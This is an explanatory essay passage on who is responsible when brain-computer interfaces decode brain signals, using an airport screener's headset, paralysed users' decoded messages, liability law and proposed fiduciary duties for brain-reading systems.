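Criminal responsibility generally requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act when someone had a duty to. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US state laws, defines an act as a bodily movement. Under the code, reflexes, convulsions and other movements that aren't a product of the person's effort or determination are not voluntary.

This definition fits brain signals badly. A paralysed man who deliberately drives a wheelchair into someone by imagining a movement hasn't moved his body, so a strict reading would excuse him. The screener's P300 also involves no movement and, like a reflex, happens without effort on her part.

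Philosophers have mostly tried to revise the definition so that it covers the wheelchair driver. In 2019 Steffen Steinert and colleagues proposed that the law recognise some events produced through brain-computer interfaces as actions, depending on the kind of control the person has. Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argued in 2020 that such actions should generally have the same standing as ordinary ones. They allowed for differences in control, because users may be less able to regulate the brain states that drive a device and to foresee what it will do.

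On either view, the case for treating the flag as the screener's act is weak. She controls whether she attends to the stream, but not which bag triggers a response, and she can't foresee which responses will cross the threshold. Counting the flag as her act would require a much looser standard than the one these philosophers propose for deliberate commands.

Even if a soldier's brain response isn't a voluntary act, she could still be responsible for something she did earlier. In *People v. Decina*, a 1956 New York case, a driver who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures had one at the wheel, and his car killed four children. The seizure wasn't a voluntary act, but the court allowed the prosecution to go ahead because he had chosen to drive. A soldier who switches on a gun knowing it will fire on her brain responses has made a similar choice. The argument is weaker if a superior ordered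 her to switch it on, and weaker still if nobody told her how often the decoder is wrong.

Asking people whether they felt in control wouldn't settle these cases. In 2013 the philosopher Pim Haselager discussed how brain-computer interfaces can disturb the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. Brain signals are noisy, so engineers add software that fills in or corrects the user's commands. A wheelchair may avoid a door frame by itself, and its user may be unsure whether they or the software steered. People can also affect a machine without any sense of agency, like the volunteers whose brain responses moved a cursor without their knowledge.

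Christoph Bublitz and colleagues asked in 2019 whether brain-computer interfaces could leave responsibility gaps, in which an interface causes harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for liability. Kamienski raises a similar worry about a misread neural signal in combat, for which people might blame the soldier, the commander, the manufacturer or the AI. A gap seems less likely at an airport, because several people there made deliberate choices about the system. The risk there is that investigators will overlook those choices.

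### A missed gun and a wrongly searched traveller

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this risk a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who barely controlled a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

A screener wearing InnerEye's headset could easily be blamed if a gun gets through and someone finds it on the plane. She was watching when the bag went past, so "the screener missed it" will sound like an explanation. InnerEye's system also records lapses of concentration, which may be used as evidence against her.

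That evidence could be much weaker than it looks. With the attention monitor from the earlier example, only about 27% of the warnings in the log would be correct. The missed gun makes inattention somewhat more likely, but the gun could also have followed another target too closely, or belonged to a type that produces a weak P300 even in attentive screeners.

The miss may not have been anyone's mistake on the day, because whoever set the threshold accepted some misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. That threshold also made some false alarms inevitable, so the same person had already accepted that some travellers would be searched needlessly, as this one was.

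The table shows what each person or company could control, and what they should mainly answer for.

| Who | What they controlled | Missed gun | Wrongly searched traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Whether she paid attention and reported problems | Wilful inattention, or silence about a gun she noticed | Very little |
| Reviewer or guard | Whether to search a flagged bag | Nothing, if the bag was never flagged | The search, if there was time and authority to refuse |
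| Employer | Whether to use the headset, shift length, staffing and checks | Relying on it without another way to catch misses | Ordering searches on flags alone |
| Decoder's maker | Design, testing and stated error rates | Hidden faults or an exaggerated detection rate | Understated false alarms |
| Whoever set the threshold | The balance between misses and false alarms | The expected share of misses | The expected share of false flags |

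The employer bears the most responsibility in both cases, because it chose the arrangement and could have changed it. It will often have set the threshold too. If the maker set the threshold and didn't explain the trade-off, the maker bears more of the responsibility.

The screener is sometimes to blame. She might see the gun clearly, notice that the system hasn't flagged the bag and keep quiet because her shift is nearly over. That silence is her failure if she had some way to speak up. But if the system shows her the flagged bags only after the stream ends, she has no reason before then to think that the decoder missed the gun.

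Compensation is likely to be uneven. A new EU directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving negligence. Passengers hurt because of a faulty decoder could have a claim against its maker. The directive doesn't cover the humiliation of a needless search or the cost of a missed flight, so travellers would have to rely on other law for those, such as data protection.

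### People who depend on decoded signals

A rule that brain signals never count as decisions would seriously harm some people. A woman who can't move or speak may use a brain-computer interface to refuse an operation, instruct a lawyer or tell her family to leave the room. If the law treated her messages only as measurements, other people would have to make these choices for her, and they might well ignore messages that the interface had decoded correctly.

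*OUR BCI* (2026) is a set of recommendations from the BCI Pioneers Coalition, which participants in trials of implanted interfaces developed with academic researchers. It reports that healthcare professionals are sometimes reluctant to tell possible candidates about trials. The coalition argues that professionals shouldn't withhold this information, because taking part is the candidate's choice. A judge who refused to accept a decoded instruction because the technology seemed risky would make the same mistake, by overriding a choice that belongs to the person giving the instruction.

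Laws on neural data could unintentionally restrict assistive devices. UNESCO notes that brain-computer interfaces may help people with motor or speech impairments return to work, but California's ban has no express exception for them. An employer that gave a paralysed worker an AI-based speech interface might be collecting neural data unlawfully, even if the worker had asked for the interface. A device that the worker owns and controls would carry less legal risk, because the ban applies to tools that the employer uses.

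The woman's messages differ from the screener's flags because she intends them and can correct them. She wants to refuse the operation, says so through the interface and sees the words on the screen before a doctor acts. The screener wanted to find guns but had no intention about that particular suitcase. This difference doesn't depend on disability. A paralysed screener who studied an X-ray and then imagined a hand movement to select "open this bag" would have made a decision. If the woman volunteered to watch three bags a second, she would be in the same position as the original screener.

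A rule based on what the person is using the signal to do, like the one for electronic signatures, would distinguish these cases. The person should also be able to check the message and take it back.

Accepting every decoded message would also fail people with paralysis. Controlled tests in the 1990s showed that helpers who steadied disabled people's hands at keyboards were writing the messages themselves, usually without realising it. Software could similarly attribute words to people that they didn't intend. In a study published in 2024, a speech interface developed at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5% of a man's words right. If errors were independent, about 22% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one error. Most errors would be harmless, but a missing "not" in a sentence about surgery could cause harm. Doctors should confirm important instructions, as they would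 with someone whose speech was hard to understand.

Interfaces can also pick up things that people don't mean to say. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University found that implants in the brain's movement areas could detect some inner speech as well as attempts to speak. They tested a lock that kept the decoder off until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. The lock lets users keep a thought to themselves while the sensors are still recording, which the screener has no way to do.

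Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) imagine a harder case, in which a paralysed person's interface reads both conscious intentions and subconscious preparatory signals so that a robotic arm moves smoothly. This seems acceptable when the arm reaches for a cup the person wants, because the preparatory signals only help carry out an intention and the person can stop the movement. If the same signals could send an email, the person might lose the chance to reconsider.

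### What a brain-reading system could owe its user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that systems that interpret brain signals should owe their users fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, like those lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients. The law imposes these duties because clients and patients hand over intimate information and can't easily check what the professional does with it. People who wear an interface are in an even weaker position, since they can't observe how it interprets their brain signals. Privacy law mainly controls who sees the data and does less to stop a system from quietly steering its user towards whatever suits the manufacturer.

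The proposal calls for building the duties into the technology, through a "guardian model" and suitable training, and backing them with legislation and outside oversight. Outside oversight seems essential, because a company that profits from steering users also has a reason to build a lenient guardian model.

A duty of confidentiality could prevent the maker from giving the screener's attention records to her manager. A duty of care could require the maker to tell her how often the decoder is wrong about her in particular. A duty of loyalty could forbid the maker from presenting a flag as her decision when she never made one, which would protect her from taking the blame for the system's failures.

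But the screener isn't the only person with something at stake. The airport bought the headset, the passengers need it to help find guns, and the traveller doesn't want it to flag his suitcase. A system designed to serve the screener's interests might conceal that she was exhausted, which the passengers would want somebody to know. Company doctors face the same conflict, and can handle it by telling an employer that a pilot is unfit to fly without revealing the diagnosis. The headset could likewise alert a supervisor that the screener needs replacing without passing on any brain data. This still wouldn't protect the traveller, because a duty to the screener doesn't cover him.

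The proposal fits people with paralysis better, because the user is usually the person the decisions affect. A decoder that served only the interests of the woman refusing surgery could still misread her. It would have to show her the sentence before sending it, because there is no other reliable way to check whether she accepts it.
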